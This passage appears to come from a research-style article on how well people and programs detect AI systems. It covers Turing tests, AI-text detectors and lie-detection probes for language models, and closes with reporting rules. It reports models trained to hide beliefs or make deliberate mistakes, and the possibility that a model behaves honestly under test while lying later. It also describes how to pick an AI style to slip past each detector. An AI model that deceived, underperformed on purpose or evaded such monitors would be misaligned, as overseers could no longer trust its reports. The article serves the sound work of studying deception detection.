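GPT-4o did far worse in the test with pairs, where judges picked it as the human only 21 percent of the time. The difference in bias can't explain this, because the judges' sensitivity also differed widely, at −0.19 in the other test and 1.14 in the test with pairs. GPT-4o had no persona there, which probably explains much of the gap.

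People seem to do better when the conversation is spoken. The judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) recognised 83.6 percent of dialogues between a person and a machine and 70.3 percent of those between two people, which gives a d′ of 1.51. Nine AI models averaged only 45 percent accuracy on the same material. Several labelled most of the dialogues human, so their accuracy depended largely on the mix of dialogues in the test.

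Small Turing tests, like small comparisons of speech quality, can miss a real difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish, based on 36 games. The judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Scoring these as 1, −1 and 0 gives an average of 0.03. This did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.865), which met the researchers' preregistered criterion. But the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from their figures, runs from −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. Even if judges really could not tell the difference, the researchers would have needed about 800 games for an 80 percent chance of showing that the average was within 0.1 of zero.

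### When the judge misses a difference that is there

Judges may do no better than chance either because AI and human output have no noticeable differences or because the judges don't use the differences that exist. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by giving the same texts to different judges. People and language models wrote answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then judged pairs of answers, one by a person and one by an AI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged answers that the same model had written.

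| Judge | Writer | d′ when asked for the AI's answer | d′ when asked for the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 much harder to recognise than GPT-4, but a simple statistical model could still usually identify the source of the text from features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. Its accuracy was 92.5 percent for GPT-5, down from 98.3 percent for GPT-4.

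The wording of the question also mattered, although both versions ask for the same information. When GPT-5 was the writer, people were much worse at finding the human's answer than the AI's. Wording can even reverse a result, as it did when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4's own answers were usually longer than people's, so length was an informative cue, but it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked for the AI's or the human's. That choice was usually right for the first question and wrong for the second.

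*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments. The human judges had been right on 54.6 percent of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right on 89.4 percent, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 on 77.9 percent. The programs could only read the transcripts, so they benefited from whatever the human judges' questions had brought out. Most of the best programs were also newer than the chatbots in the transcripts, and may have seen those chatbots' text in training.

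Human judges were right 68.5 percent of the time when the AI had no persona but only 39.9 percent of the time, worse than guessing, when it had one. The overall average of 54.6 percent hides this difference because it is close to what guessing would produce. Reversing the judges' answers would therefore help only someone who already knew the AI was using a persona.

Averages also hide weak spots in the programs. GPTZero was right only 59 percent of the time about ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did just as poorly on AI with a persona, which hardly affected GPTZero. Someone trying to avoid detection would use ELIZA against GPTZero and AI with a persona against Claude Opus 4.6, and would do about equally well against both. Speech detectors in ASVspoof 5 had a similar problem with MaryTTS, an old system unlike those in their training data.

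### Detecting lies

Most lie detectors for language models work like speech detectors, in that they give each reply a score and someone chooses a threshold. One type, the linear probe, uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive statements, then find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. To score a new reply, they calculate this sum for each token (a word or part of a word) and take the average.

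*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. But the result depends on where the threshold is set, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in how the published code set it.

The method as described averages the token scores within each reply and sets the threshold so that 1 percent of ordinary replies exceed it. The code instead pooled all the token scores and set the threshold so that 1 percent of tokens exceeded it. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The probe's scores had not changed, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and the old one must have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary replies.

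A detector that catches 73.2 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest replies would still have low precision if lies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, about 7 percent of the detector's alarms would be correct.

### New kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on one kind of lie also work on another. For the first kind, they instructed models to give false answers to trivia questions that the same models answered correctly under neutral instructions. For the second, they trained 13 models to hide something without being instructed to. One model assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English.

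The table shows the median balanced accuracy and area under the ROC curve for three detectors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Accuracy, instructed lies | Accuracy, trained lies | Area, instructed lies | Area, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
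| Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the first two detectors had the same area under the curve but very different accuracies. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The "did you lie?" probe came close to that accuracy, while the other probe was hardly better than guessing. Much of this difference seems to come from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set both thresholds on replies to ordinary requests, much as a bank might use its genuine calls, and only one still worked on the trained lies.

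To find out why the probes did worse on trained lies, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The probe that used the reply was still at chance, so it failed on this kind of lie even when the model hadn't been trained to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that it did worse on the trained lies because of the model's training.

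A fourth detector, a language model that read each model's written reasoning as well as its reply, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same kind of written reasoning to check that the models held the hidden beliefs.

Lie detectors can also learn shortcuts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 replies from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. For example, a probe that has learned to recognise instructions to deceive can do well when only the lies follow such instructions, but it cannot tell lies from true answers when both follow the same instructions.

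*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a test for this kind of failure. The researchers train a probe on models instructed to deceive, then test it on three other kinds of lie. In two of them, a model hides what it knows from a user who seems dangerous, either by denying the knowledge or by choosing a wrong answer. In the third, it contradicts its established description of itself. Only one of the four models has data for all three, so differences between models could partly reflect which lies each model's data includes.

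### Why lies are harder to label

Anyone who uses a program to make a speech clip knows that the clip is fake. To label a model's reply as a lie, however, researchers need to know what the model believed when it gave the reply. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give three reasons why this is difficult. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something, but they argue that the same difficulties affect simpler lies.

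A model's false statement may be a reflex. For example, developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may have learned only to respond to that name, much as an opossum plays dead without reasoning about what a predator thinks.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether a reply is deceptive. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which the test counts as dishonest, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression as a novelist would. It may have been writing fiction and assumed the user knew that. A detector that calls this reply honest could therefore be right or wrong.

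The third is that instructions can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think Gemini may have actually believed it. Researchers include similar false claims about identity among the lies they use to check whether detectors carry over, so a detector that fails on those claims may be failing on something that isn't a lie.

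Even labels based on checking a model's answers against the facts can be wrong. A widely used set of test lies comes from multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. It labels a reply as a lie if the model answers correctly in a harmless context but incorrectly for a user who seems to want to cause harm. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with the marked answer for 34 percent of the replies labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. A disputed answer does not always make the label wrong, since a model can believe an incorrect answer and lie about it. But if 34 percent of the labelled lies were actually honest, a perfect detector would appear to miss 34 percent of lies, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.83.

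Researchers can look for separate evidence that a model holds a belief. Cooney and colleagues asked the models that hid a belief about the user's gender to translate sentences into languages where the grammar depends on that gender. After training, the newer of their two base models used the hidden belief in 78 percent of such new situations, which is good evidence that it had learned more than a fixed denial. But proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already one way of detecting the lie, so test sets built like this leave out lies that no current method can expose.

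Unlike a recording, a model may also react to the test. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like the one about the secret service agent, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would, but it rarely gave this answer for prompts from real users. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect during a test and save subtler ones for later, though they know of no study of this in lie detection.

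Nobody knows how often models lie in ordinary use either. A bank can estimate how common fake calls are by ringing customers back to check whether they really called. Researchers have no equally reliable way to check a sample of replies for lies, so they have to assume a base rate to estimate a lie detector's precision in ordinary use.

### A reporting standard

Anyone who publishes a test of AI deception could avoid most of the failures described so far by following these rules:

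- Name the judge, the question and the conditions. The key points of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* present a same-speaker result as if listeners had been looking for fakes.
- Give both error rates. GPT-4o's 77 percent pass rate means little without the 71 percent for real people.
- Fix the threshold before the test, and check the code that sets it. T45 accepted every fake in ASVspoof 5 at the threshold fixed in advance, and a coding mistake inflated the linear probe's result.
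- Report the worst case as well as the average. GPTZero's high average hid its trouble with ELIZA.
- Test on sources that the detector has not trained on. Speech detectors that did well on studio recordings failed on celebrity clips, and lie detectors that caught instructed lies missed trained ones.
- State the precision at several plausible base rates. Even a detector with 1 percent of each error gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare enough.
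- Use an equivalence test, with a margin chosen beforehand, to support a claim of no difference. The Finnish Turing test counted as a pass after only 36 games.
- For lies, publish the evidence that the model believed something other than what it said. Without it, readers can't tell whether a detector missed a lie or correctly ignored a reflex, a role or a changed belief.
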